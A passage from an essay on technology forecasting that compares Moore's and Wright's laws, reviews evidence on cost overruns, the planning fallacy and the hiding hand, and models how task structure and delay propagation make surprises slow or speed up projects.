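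Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using random-walk versions of both laws. They based the Wright forecasts on actual later production, which a real forecaster would not know. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. The two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

If cumulative production grows at a steady percentage, the two laws are equivalent, as the relation μ = ωr implies. Its growth can be steady even when yearly output isn't, because one year's output is usually a small part of the total. Suppose an industry has made 1,000 machines and normally makes 100 a year. If a recession halves output, cumulative production rises by 5% instead of 10%, which leaves the total less than 5% lower than it would have been. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate rule for this effect. If σ is the volatility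 of production and g is its average growth rate, the growth of cumulative production has a variance of about σ² × tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. When production grows by 10% a year, cumulative production is about 22% as volatile as production.

We can therefore infer little from the near tie about which law would predict better if production changed pace, and Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to find out. The answer affects what counts as a surprise, because if production drives costs down, a slump in demand holds back the technology as well as the firms that sell it.

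World War II provides a better test, because the US government ordered huge quantities of equipment for military reasons, regardless of how costs were changing. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), by Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer, used extensive data on this production and attributed the fall in unit costs to production experience and to progress that would have happened anyway, in roughly similar proportions. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki found that government orders raised productivity in wartime aircraft plants, mainly those short of capacity. This supports a causal effect of demand, though perhaps not the gradual learning people usually have in mind when they cite Wright's law.

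*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* finds exponential improvement in all 28 of the technological domains it covers. It concludes that when a technology passes through many designs, Moore's law, which relates improvement to time, is a better description than experience curves, which relate it to cumulative production. Experience curves may suit a single design made in a single factory. An aircraft plant in 1943 is much closer to that situation than the semiconductor industry is, so the wartime results may overstate how much production matters for chips.

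Solar costs may soon help show whether Moore's law or Wright's law forecasts better. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 if they kept growing at current rates. Growth has to slow before then, and when it does, the two laws will give different forecasts. Moore's law predicts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law predicts $12 to $15 under plausible deployment scenarios.

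Anyone who uses Wright's law must also forecast production, which adds error. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts deployment with S-curves, which rise exponentially at first and then level off. Its 90% interval for solar electricity generation in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. If cumulative production varied by the same factor, Wright's law would give a nearly threefold range of module prices, even without other sources of error.

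### Technologies without a record

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, corn and cane sugar. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but it also gives the forecasts some benefit of hindsight. The significance test used each technology's full record, and a forecaster halfway through that record couldn't have known whether the improvement would last. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose for ten would probably have failed the test, which would have excluded some of the worst forecasting errors. The results therefore apply to fields that someone already knows will keep improving. A forecaster who knows only that a field has improved so far should expect larger errors.

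Failed technologies rarely have a performance curve, which is a more serious problem. To enter the database that Nagy and colleagues used, a technology needed at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data. A product that never reached the market, or that its makers abandoned after four years, would not qualify. Nagy and colleagues hoped that pooling many datasets would make the biases random rather than systematic. That could work for measurement errors but not for survivorship, because the missing cases nearly all went badly. Lafond and colleagues are more cautious and warn of a strong sample bias, since the series come from published studies of experience curves, and researchers tend to draw such curves for products that got cheaper.

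The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has a list of the missing technologies. It should matter most for forecasts of new technologies, which could still fail early, and least for price forecasts of established ones. The sample is also narrow in that 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, many with records that end around 1970.

Some of the flaws in the data probably make the forecasts look worse than they should. Television sets, for example, improved greatly in quality, so the price of a set doesn't reflect all of the progress. Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner data would reduce the forecast errors.

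### When the trend changes

A field's trend can also change permanently, which economists call a structural break. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the number of components on a chip at first doubled every year, then every 18 months and later every two years. Someone who assumed it would keep doubling every year would have expected a thousandfold increase over a decade, but doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks, but several technologies in their data went through them, so the errors they measured include the effects of breaks. They conclude that breaks are not so large or common that they make forecasting useless, which seems right for the technologies they tested.

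A technology's rate of improvement can change even when nothing unexpected happens, because the parts of its cost can fall at different rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building solar and wind farms into equipment and everything else, such as cabling, labour and permits. For solar, both have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen.

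Suppose the two parts of the cost of wind power start out equal. The total falls by about 2% a year at first. After 30 years, the turbine accounts for less than a quarter of the total, which now falls by less than 1% a year, although neither part's trend has changed. The decline slows only because the turbine's share has shrunk, but someone who had extended the early trend in the total would attribute the slowdown to a blocker. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall much below $35. When they forecast the latest years of data using only the earlier ones, the results were statistically consistent with what had happened.

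Other recent tests of trend forecasts have had mixed results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a study that fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. The actual numbers for 2014 to 2018 all fell within its prediction intervals, though four years is a short test. The review also covers a 2021 comparison of forecasting methods for six energy technologies. Every method, including Moore's law, Wright's law and expert judgement, tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. In Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts, by contrast, progress was slightly slower than predicted. Six technologies in one sector are too few to establish that trend forecasts are generally too pessimistic, but the result makes it harder to believe that they are generally too optimistic.

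In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues applied the random-walk method to the costs of a whole energy system. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that renewable costs have since typically stayed within the 95% intervals of such forecasts. That is reassuring, but the intervals are so wide that costs would have to change dramatically to leave them in a few years.

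Most of this testing also comes from one circle of researchers. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews their decade of work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. But they have criticised weak methods in their own field. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) points to several forecasts that were unreliable because of overfitting, biased selection of data or ad hoc assumptions.

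Adding more information about a field to a simple trend does not always improve forecasts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested this for a different kind of forecast, the chance that the best available performance in some capability would advance in a given year. One model used four predictors drawn from the history of past advances, and another added twenty indicators describing the products on the market. Each made 2,393 predictions for 2005 to 2023. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in most years, and when the larger model gave an advance a high probability, that probability was usually too high. Like the combined formula that Nagy and colleagues rejected, the extra indicators seem to have captured chance patterns in the past data.

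Young technologies are the hardest to forecast because they have so little history to extend. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) studied electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water. Estimates of how fast their cost falls with production are scarce and uncertain. It is also unclear whether manufacturers learn from the production of other electrolyser types and other regions, or only from their own. Atouife and Jenkins found that different plausible assumptions about this led to widely different cost paths. A longer record would help. With only three yearly changes (m = 3), the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) in Farmer and Lafond's formula is infinite, so the formula gives no finite value for the expected squared error.

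## Does the direction of surprise come from the field or from the forecaster?

Nuclear plants overran their budgets, and solar modules became cheaper than forecasters expected. A bad forecast can produce a surprise as easily as an unusual outcome can. Planners may have set their estimates for reactors too low, and energy agencies may have underestimated how far solar prices would fall. If that were the whole explanation, the records of overruns and falling prices would be evidence about forecasters' habits, and the type of technology would matter only because different people forecast each one.

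### Optimism about one's own plans

Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for believing that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. They attributed it to the inside view, the habit of estimating a project step by step.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses how much longer they would need. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as poorly as it possibly could, they predicted only 49. These averages exclude four students who had not submitted two semesters later. The others took 64% longer than they had predicted, the same percentage by which nuclear plants ran late in the Boston University data. The match is a coincidence, but the students' delays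 show that people can be badly late even when the work involves no complicated technology.

A later pair of experiments kept the task the same and varied how people forecast it. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group simply predicted when they would finish, expecting to take 5.5 days on average, and took 6.8. A second group first recalled when they usually finished such assignments, which was about a day before the deadline, then predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group did the same recall but also described how this assignment could end up as late as usual. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

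The researchers then asked 123 other students to predict when members of the first group would finish. These observers expected 8.5 days. The same assignments were therefore finished later than the students doing them had predicted but earlier than the observers had predicted, so the forecaster's point of view alone reversed the direction of the surprise.

Correcting for optimism shifted the middle of the forecasts but did not narrow their spread or make them more accurate. The students whose predictions were right on average still missed by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 days for the first group, because some finished early and others late.

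This is good evidence that forecasters can create blockers by themselves, but it doesn't explain why some types of project overrun so much more than others. Nuclear plants cost about twice their budgets on average, while solar farms came in slightly under. For optimism to explain that gap, reactor planners would have to be far more optimistic than solar planners, and there would have to be a reason for the difference. Optimism doesn't explain the IT results either, because it should raise the typical overrun as well as the extreme ones, and the median IT project finished on budget.

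### Low estimates that win approval

Money is one possible explanation. In 2013, after San Francisco's new Transbay Terminal went about $300 million over budget, the city's former mayor Willie Brown wrote that "the first budget is really just a down payment". He added that no project would be approved if the public knew its true cost in advance.

Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, argues that the main cause of overruns is competition for funding, which favors promoters who understate costs and overstate benefits. Flyvbjerg reasons that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and would shrink as planners gained experience. Instead, cost estimates have mostly been too low, and the errors have not shrunk.

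The inference is weaker than it looks, because experience does not reliably cure honest optimism. The students who had just recalled their habit of finishing close to deadlines still predicted that they would finish well before this one. Flyvbjerg's later work allows for both causes. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) presents one model in which executives fool themselves and another in which they fool others. We can't tell which happened from final costs alone, since both produce estimates that are too low.

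Incentives could explain part of the difference between types of project. A company that builds a solar farm with its own money gains little from underestimating the cost, whereas a promoter who spends public money may never have to pay for the overrun. But some promoters of large projects risk their own money, as Westinghouse did at Vogtle, and their projects still overrun badly.

Overruns can also arise when every estimate is honest and correct on average. Suppose a government is choosing among ten projects, each of which would cost $100 million. The estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $20 million, and the government builds the project with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning estimate will be about $69 million. The project then costs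 $100 million, an overrun of about 45%. Where promoters do exaggerate, the overrun is larger because the most exaggerated proposal wins, which Flyvbjerg calls the "survival of the unfittest".

The size of the overrun depends on how uncertain the estimates were. With a standard deviation of $5 million instead of $20 million, the winning estimate would be about $92 million and the overrun about 8%. Governments that choose projects in the same way will therefore see larger overruns for technologies whose costs are harder to estimate. The selection effect comes from how people use forecasts, but its strength depends on how hard costs in the field are to estimate. Nuclear overruns could therefore result from selection and still depend on the technology.

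### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that planners' ignorance of difficulties was often fortunate. His *Development Projects Observed* (1967), a study of projects financed by the World Bank, describes the Karnaphuli paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, built to use nearby bamboo forests. Soon after the mill opened, 85% of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from other parts of the country, used lumber and looked for faster-growing species. The mill survived, with a more varied supply of raw material than its planners had intended. Hirschman argued that the planners would probably never have built it if they had foreseen the trouble.

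Hirschman drew from such cases the general principle that people underestimate both difficulties and their own ability to solve problems, and that the two errors roughly cancel out. He described a "hiding hand" that conceals the difficulties and so tricks people into starting projects they can in fact complete. He called the principle speculative and admitted that some projects fail, but thought that it typically applied.

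If Hirschman's hiding hand principle holds, counting overruns makes projects look worse than they are, because the good surprises appear in the benefits. Flyvbjerg tested this in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016) by comparing errors in cost forecasts with errors in benefit forecasts. If Hirschman were right, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. The average project cost substantially more than forecast and delivered substantially less, and the test rejected the hiding hand at p < 0.0001. Flyvbjerg adds that Hirschman studied too few projects and picked them by their outcomes, which would favour projects that recovered from trouble. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "malevolent hiding hand" for the more common pattern, in which planners overlook both high costs and low benefits.

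Several scholars objected to Flyvbjerg's test of the hiding hand. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called it an attack on a straw man and found that the hiding hand was more common than the planning fallacy in a sample of 161 World Bank projects. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, argued that the statistical method was at fault, not the principle, which describes an unconscious tendency of project managers. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, accepted some of the criticism of Hirschman but disputed Flyvbjerg's conclusions.

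Flyvbjerg and Ika partly measure different things. Flyvbjerg asks whether benefits made up for extra costs relative to the forecasts, which is a fair test of whether the two underestimates cancel out. Ika relates the hiding hand to how well projects performed, and a project can perform well without meeting its original forecast. Ika's projects also come from the lender that Hirschman studied, so they may suit the original claim better but be less representative of projects in general. Flyvbjerg's result is stronger evidence against the claim that the principle typically applies.

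Neither result changes much for forecasts of cost or completion dates. Even in Hirschman's best example, the new sources of pulp were more expensive and difficult than the original plan. The managers' creativity saved the mill, but the bamboo's death was still a blocker. If Hirschman was right, ignorance mainly affects which projects people attempt. Some technologies may exist only because their builders did not know how hard they would be, in which case a record of late projects would include successes that better forecasters would never have started.

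### Cautious forecasts of solar power

For solar, forecasters made the opposite error and expected costs to fall far too slowly. Nine teams using integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy and the climate, produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. Way and colleagues report that the projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and that none reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, so by 2020 an installation cost about 20% of its 2010 price, rather than the 77% implied by the average projection. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, also kept projecting costs that were too high, even in its scenarios with the fastest technological progress.

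The teams presented their figures as projections rather than forecasts, and their caution came partly from how they build their models. Many of the models let costs fall as production grows, then calculate the cheapest mix of technologies as if the future were fully known. Without restrictions, such a model would project solar panels being installed faster than anyone could build them. Modellers therefore limit the speed of deployment and often set a floor on costs. Actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. Way and colleagues found no empirical evidence for the floors and point out that the restrictions always make green technologies look more expensive.

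This error again depends on both the forecaster and the field. The same institutions did better with mature technologies such as fossil fuels. A cost floor harms a forecast only in a field that is improving quickly. The error has also been slow to disappear. In 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* still described many projections for solar and batteries as overly pessimistic.

Extending a cost curve is a useful check on all this, because the result isn't affected by a forecaster's concern for reputation and has no lower limit on cost unless somebody adds one. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such curves with structured surveys of experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They checked forecasts starting from various past years, up to a decade earlier, against actual costs in 2019. The six technologies were nuclear electricity,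 solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*

The curve-based forecasts came from four versions of Moore's law and Wright's law. Their medians were closer than the experts' to the 2019 cost for five of the six technologies, and their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely to contain that cost. But CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that every method produced medians that were too high for five of the six technologies.

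The experts' additional error came from the forecasters themselves. The error they shared with the curves is harder to blame on caution, because the curves only extended each technology's past trend. Costs did fall faster than before, and Meng and colleagues suggest this happened because policies, markets and social pressure changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the five technologies may reflect one large cause of faster progress rather than five separate ones, since they benefited from the same policies. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that curves will generally be more accurate than experts.

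Meng and colleagues also compared experts' forecasts of costs in 2030 with forecasts from the curves for ten technologies. The curves gave lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones. If the curves turn out to be right, energy experts are too pessimistic about modular technologies and too optimistic about the others, a pattern that general caution could not produce.

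Experts may also know more about a technology than their cost forecasts reflect. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method, developed by Sievert and colleagues, in which experts rate how complex each component's design is and how much it has to be customised for each site, instead of estimating costs. The researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. This is a small test on technologies whose history the researchers already knew. Still, the result is what we would expect if a technology's properties influence its costs and experts can recognise those properties even when they forecast costs badly.

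### The same forecasters on AI and on climate technology

A clean test would ask the same forecasters about different fields. The closest example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects) took part. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

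Most of the 172 questions concern the distant future, but 38 had answers by mid-2025, as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports. Four of them were about AI benchmarks. One asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these results, with the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on the AI questions:

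| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | happened |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | happened |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | happened |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | happened |
| CO₂ captured from the air in 2024 | 0.32 megatonnes | 0.60 megatonnes | 0.01 megatonnes |
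| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power in 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI and overestimated the two climate technologies. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about one thirtieth of what the superforecasters had predicted and one sixtieth of what the experts had predicted.

In all six rows, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. That made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about the climate technologies. A forecaster who reacted to the AI results by becoming more optimistic about technology in general would have done worse on hydrogen and carbon capture. On these questions, the choice of forecaster mattered less than the subject. For example, the two groups' forecasts of the price of hydrogen were $1 apart, while the actual price was $3 above the closer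 forecast.

This counts against the idea that one fixed bias among forecasters explains every surprise, but less against the idea that their biases vary with the subject. In 2022, people may have been sceptical of claims about AI and hopeful about climate technology for reasons unrelated to how either field works. After a decade of forecasts that were too cautious about solar, some forecasters may have overcorrected and expected hydrogen to follow the same path. The tournament can't rule this out.

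The comparison in the table is also less controlled than it looks. The superforecasters came from the same pool throughout, but the AI and climate experts were largely different people. Participants also tried to persuade one another, so the superforecasters and experts probably shared some mistakes, and the gap between them may understate how much forecasters can differ.

Six questions are a small sample, and they are not independent. Progress in large language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, so a forecaster who underestimated those models would miss all three. A 20% chance is not negligible, so the QuALITY result alone should not have astonished anyone. The olympiad result is the strongest evidence of the four, because a 2.3% probability comes close to ruling it out.

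The outcomes also differ in kind. A benchmark records the best score any AI system has achieved, so one successful laboratory is enough to raise it. The figure for carbon capture measures how much equipment companies have built and run, which takes money, sites and construction crews. The cost of hydrogen includes the electricity and the rest of the plant as well as the electrolyser. Two of the six technologies that Meng and colleagues examined were types of electrolyser. Costs in 2019 were lower than forecast for five of the six, so at least one type of electrolyser had become cheaper than expected. A few years later, the cost of finished hydrogen disappointed forecasters. The direction of surprise can therefore differ between a component and the product that depends on it, and the tournament may have compared laboratory results with construction at least as much as AI with climate technology.

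An unbiased baseline would help to separate these explanations. Over the 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. An average over such different questions can't show whether AI progressed faster than its own trend or only faster than people expected.

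More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including some on hydrogen, carbon capture from the air and the share of electricity from solar and wind. If the participants turn out to have underestimated solar and wind but overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, general enthusiasm for climate technology could not explain both errors.

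## Which features of a field make surprises delay it or speed it up?

Suppose ten teams each work on a separate task that takes one year on average, and no team's progress affects another's. The expected wait for a product is 2.93 years if it needs all ten results, but 0.1 years, or about five weeks, if any one of them is enough. The tasks and the uncertainty about them are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many tasks have to succeed.

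These figures assume that the times follow an exponential distribution, in which an unfinished task has the same chance of finishing in the next week however long the team has already worked on it. With ten tasks under way, results come ten times as often as with one, so the first arrives after a tenth of a year on average. Nine tasks then remain, and the next result takes another ninth of a year. The average wait for all ten is 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1 = 2.93 years, and the last two tasks account for more than half of it.

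If every task took exactly a year, the wait would be one year in both cases, so the whole gap comes from uncertainty. A product that needs all ten results has to wait for the slowest team, even if the others finish early. When one result is enough, the product only has to wait for the fastest team. More uncertainty therefore delays the first product and speeds up the second, because it makes the slowest task slower and the fastest one faster.

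A planner who expects everything to take a year will therefore be too optimistic when all ten tasks are needed and too pessimistic when any one is enough. All ten finish within the year only 1% of the time, whereas at least one does so more than 99.99% of the time. The planner makes this mistake even though one year is the correct average for each task. Someone who knew the formula could forecast 2.93 years for all ten and 0.1 years for the first, and would be right on average in both cases. The structure of the work biases only forecasts that ignore it, but it is easy to ignore when estimating each step separately.

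When tasks follow one another, early finishes make up for late ones, so ten tasks whose average durations add up to ten years take ten years on average. The bias toward delay appears when separate strands of work must all be finished before a project can go ahead, as when a power plant can't open without its turbine, permit and grid connection.

Correlation between the tasks' times weakens both effects. The exponential distribution is rather extreme, so suppose instead that the times are normally distributed, with an average of 12 months and a standard deviation of 3. If the ten tasks are independent, the slowest takes 16.6 months on average and the fastest 7.4. If they tend to run late or early together, both averages are closer to 12 months. With a correlation of ρ between every pair, their distance from 12 is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, giving 14.3 and 9.7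 months. At a correlation of 1, all ten tasks take the same time, which averages 12 months.

Correlation between attempts is mainly a problem for people who count on having many of them. Ten laboratories that all rely on the same mistaken theory of a material are little more useful than one. If a product needs all ten results, correlation shortens the expected wait, as long as the average time for each task stays the same. But in real projects, tasks often run late together because one delays the next, which also raises the average.

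### How delays spread through a project

Electricians can't wire a floor until another crew has poured the concrete. If the schedule leaves a week between the two jobs, a four-day delay to the concrete doesn't affect the electricians, but a ten-day delay makes them three days late, and they may then hold up the plasterers. Project managers traditionally watch the critical path, a chain of tasks from start to finish with no spare time between them, because a delay to any task on it delays the whole project.

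Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022), in *Activity networks determine project performance*, argue that in large projects most of the risk lies elsewhere. They borrow a result from percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through porous rock. Let p be the probability that a late task makes a given follower late, and let ⟨k⟩ be the average number of tasks that directly follow each task. A late task then makes p⟨k⟩ others late on average. Suppose ⟨k⟩ is 2 and p is 0.3. One late task leads to 0.6 more, those lead to 0.36 more, and the whole chain averages 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 tasks. With p at 0.45, the average is 10. Once p reaches 0.5, each late task produces at least one more on average, and only the size of the project limits the chain. The threshold is

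p_c = 1/⟨k⟩.

The damage therefore isn't proportional to its cause. A manager who cuts a little spare time from every part of a schedule may notice no harm until the project crosses the threshold.

Vazquez and colleagues tested this on 323 schedules from 77 construction projects worth more than $10 billion in total. Each schedule had between 100 and 16,000 tasks. To estimate p, they calculated how often a completed task's delay was longer than the spare time before the next task. They also measured the share of tasks whose delay was longer than the project could absorb. This share was under 1% below the threshold and rose gradually above it, to about 15% in some projects. Some projects above the threshold also stayed under 1%, which fits the theory because a chain of delays can still die out by chance.

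The critical path was a poor guide to delays. Larger projects had a smaller share of their tasks on it, and a risk measure based on its length did not correlate significantly with the share of tasks that were seriously late.

The evidence for the threshold is weaker than it looks, because the researchers calculated both p and the share of late tasks from the same delays. If a project has long delays and little spare time, both numbers will be high whether or not delays spread as the theory describes. The change occurring near 1/⟨k⟩ is more convincing, because that value depends on the layout of the schedule. All four researchers work at Nodes & Links, which makes software for managing construction projects and so has an interest in showing that the traditional method falls short.

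A follow-up paper, *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (Vazquez, 2023), estimated how late whole projects would be. It treats a project's delay as roughly the largest amount by which any task's delay exceeds its spare time, which is the same arithmetic as waiting for the slowest of ten teams. For one construction schedule, this gives a 95% chance of finishing more than about 42 years late. For most of the 118 schedules in the sample, the corresponding figure is around ten years. Those delays are hard to believe because the calculation leaves out managers, who move crews, change the order of work and replace contractors long before a task runs decades late. The calculation is probably right about the direction of the effect, but people can do a lot to shorten the delays.

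Large delays can also dominate work done in sequence. Vazquez (2022), in *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance*, explains that when delays have a heavy tail, a very large total nearly always comes from one huge delay rather than many moderate ones. The average delay is then higher than the typical one. In the lognormal curve that Vazquez fitted to construction tasks, the average is about twice the median, so a planner who adds up median delays will allow for only about half the expected total delay.

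Late finishes delay later tasks much more often than early finishes speed them up. If a task needs three earlier ones, a delay to any of them can make it late, but it can start early only if all three finish early. If each of the three is as likely to be early as late, independently of the others, the next task will start late seven times out of eight. Even when it could start early, the crew may be busy on another site.

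### Chain reactions in software

Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated chain reactions to see whether they could explain the fat tail of IT costs. Each system had 300 components, each with a planned cost of one unit. Of these, 148 affected no others, 150 affected between one and five others, and two hubs affected 25 and 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran by up to 280 units, with every amount equally likely. Every component it affected then overran by the same amount, and so on down the chain.

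Without these dependencies, no simulated project could have cost twice its budget, since the most it could overrun was 280 units on a budget of 300. Hundreds of the projects with dependencies cost more than 28.7 times their budget, which is possible only if at least 30 components overrun. Above that level, the costs fitted a Pareto tail with an α of 1.5, counted the same way as for the real projects. The original overruns had no fat tail, so the dependencies must have created it.

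The simulation's settings, however, made large chain reactions likely. Each component affected 1.5 others on average, which puts the percolation threshold at 0.67, and every overrun was passed on, which amounts to a p of 1. Every simulated project also went over budget, while the median real one did not. The simulated tail began at 28.7 times the budget, compared with twice in the real data. The simulation shows that dependencies can turn ordinary problems into extreme overruns, but not how often they did so in real IT projects.

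Connections can also spread good surprises if they carry knowledge. Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention a theory that a few scientists produce far more than most because they tend to work on several related projects at once, so a breakthrough in one can lead to breakthroughs in the others. A researcher can use a colleague's new method straight away, while a construction crew gains little when the crew before it finishes early.

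### When one success is enough

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, examined how many competing projects the US Air Force should pay for when it needed only one to succeed. When several projects run at once, most of the work never reaches the final product. Nelson concluded that paying for several makes most sense when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

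Suppose a working design is worth $100 million, and each attempt costs $10 million and has an independent 30% chance of success. The first attempt adds $30 million in expected value. The second matters only if the first fails, so it adds 70% as much, or $21 million. The third adds $14.7 million, the fourth $10.3 million and the fifth $7.2 million, which is less than it costs. The sponsor should therefore pay for four attempts, which gives a 76% chance that at least one works. If each attempt cost $5 million, the sponsor should pay for six, which would raise the chance to 88%.

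Scherer (2007), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that it pays to support more approaches when the benefits are larger or when each approach is less likely to work. If the design in the example were worth $1 billion, the sponsor should pay for 10 attempts if each had a 30% chance of success, but 22 if each had a 10% chance. Scherer also found that sponsors do better if they hold back some approaches and try them only if the first ones fail. Most of this gain comes from adding a second round.

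Scherer also considered cases where the main question is how valuable each result will be. If most results are worth little and a few are worth a great deal, the best number of trials falls as the cost of each trial rises. A sponsor who keeps only the best result then benefits from uncertainty, because an unusually good result raises the payoff and an unusually bad one costs no more than a mediocre one.

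Prototypes let sponsors drop failures before they become expensive. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, reports that testing a preliminary jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million and predicted the final engine's performance much better than a design study could. Serious problems could still appear after a company had spent more than $150 million. At those prices, testing ten preliminary engines would have cost about as much as taking one engine through most of its development.

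### Fighters that changed on the way

Klein's main example is a set of six fighter planes. Their makers designed each one for a particular mission, around a particular engine and usually alongside new electronics. Four ended up with different engines and three with different electronics. Five airframes needed extensive modification, and three planes took on quite different roles. Only one plane kept both its planned technology and its planned role. It became less important than intended because another fighter, designed for something else, could already do the job about as well. In a wider survey of 24 weapon systems, only three used the engine first chosen for them.

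Each change of engine delayed the plane concerned, because its makers had to redo work they had thought finished. The changes were less of a problem for aviation as a whole, because several manufacturers were developing engines at once. The best engines went into many kinds of aircraft, from airliners to supersonic fighters, including some their designers hadn't planned for. An aircraft maker whose chosen engine failed could often switch to one of these.

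Even with a choice of engines, a single project still ran into mostly bad surprises. Rival engines helped to rescue individual planes and raised the standard for later ones, but a plane's engine, radar and airframe must all work together, and Klein found very few cases in which the finished system performed better than planned. In ten of the twelve radar programmes he examined, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it, mostly to make the equipment reliable.

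In a comment published alongside Klein's paper, Scherer, then working on a Harvard study of weapons programmes, argued that people had caused most of the departures from plan. Companies gave unrealistic estimates to win contracts, officials chose to wait for better performance, and money ran short. Scherer guessed that technical difficulties that were both unforeseeable and unavoidable caused less than 30% of the variation in time and cost. For example, the developers of one fighter that went through four engines had known from the start that they might use any of them.

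Klein replied that the fighter with the most urgent schedule had needed the most extensive modifications, which is hard to explain if delays came from officials holding out for perfection. Klein also doubted that anyone knew how far to discount a company's optimistic figures, because the errors varied so much. The 30% figure is a guess, and neither economist had data to settle the matter. The answer affects how much parallel paths can help. Developing a second engine in parallel protects a plane against a technical failure in the first, but it doesn't correct a deliberately low estimate.

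Scherer also saw a limit to the value of cheap prototypes. Developers find out early whether a design can work at all, but they often learn how reliable it is and what it costs to run only near the end. Early tests are therefore better at eliminating designs that don't work than designs that keep breaking down. Parallel efforts also spread the best engineers across many teams, and Scherer had seen managers overwhelmed by the number of options.

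### A model of improvement by trial and error

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009, published in *PNAS* in 2011), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues developed a model in which both kinds of arithmetic apply at once. The model treats a technology as a collection of parts whose costs add up to the total. Changing one part also affects the cost of others. For example, replacing a factory's forklift with a conveyor belt might also change the cost of loading and packing. In the simplest version, changing any part affects the costs of d parts, including its own.

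Improvement happens through repeated attempts:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. If their combined cost is lower than before, keep all the new costs. Otherwise, go back to the old ones.

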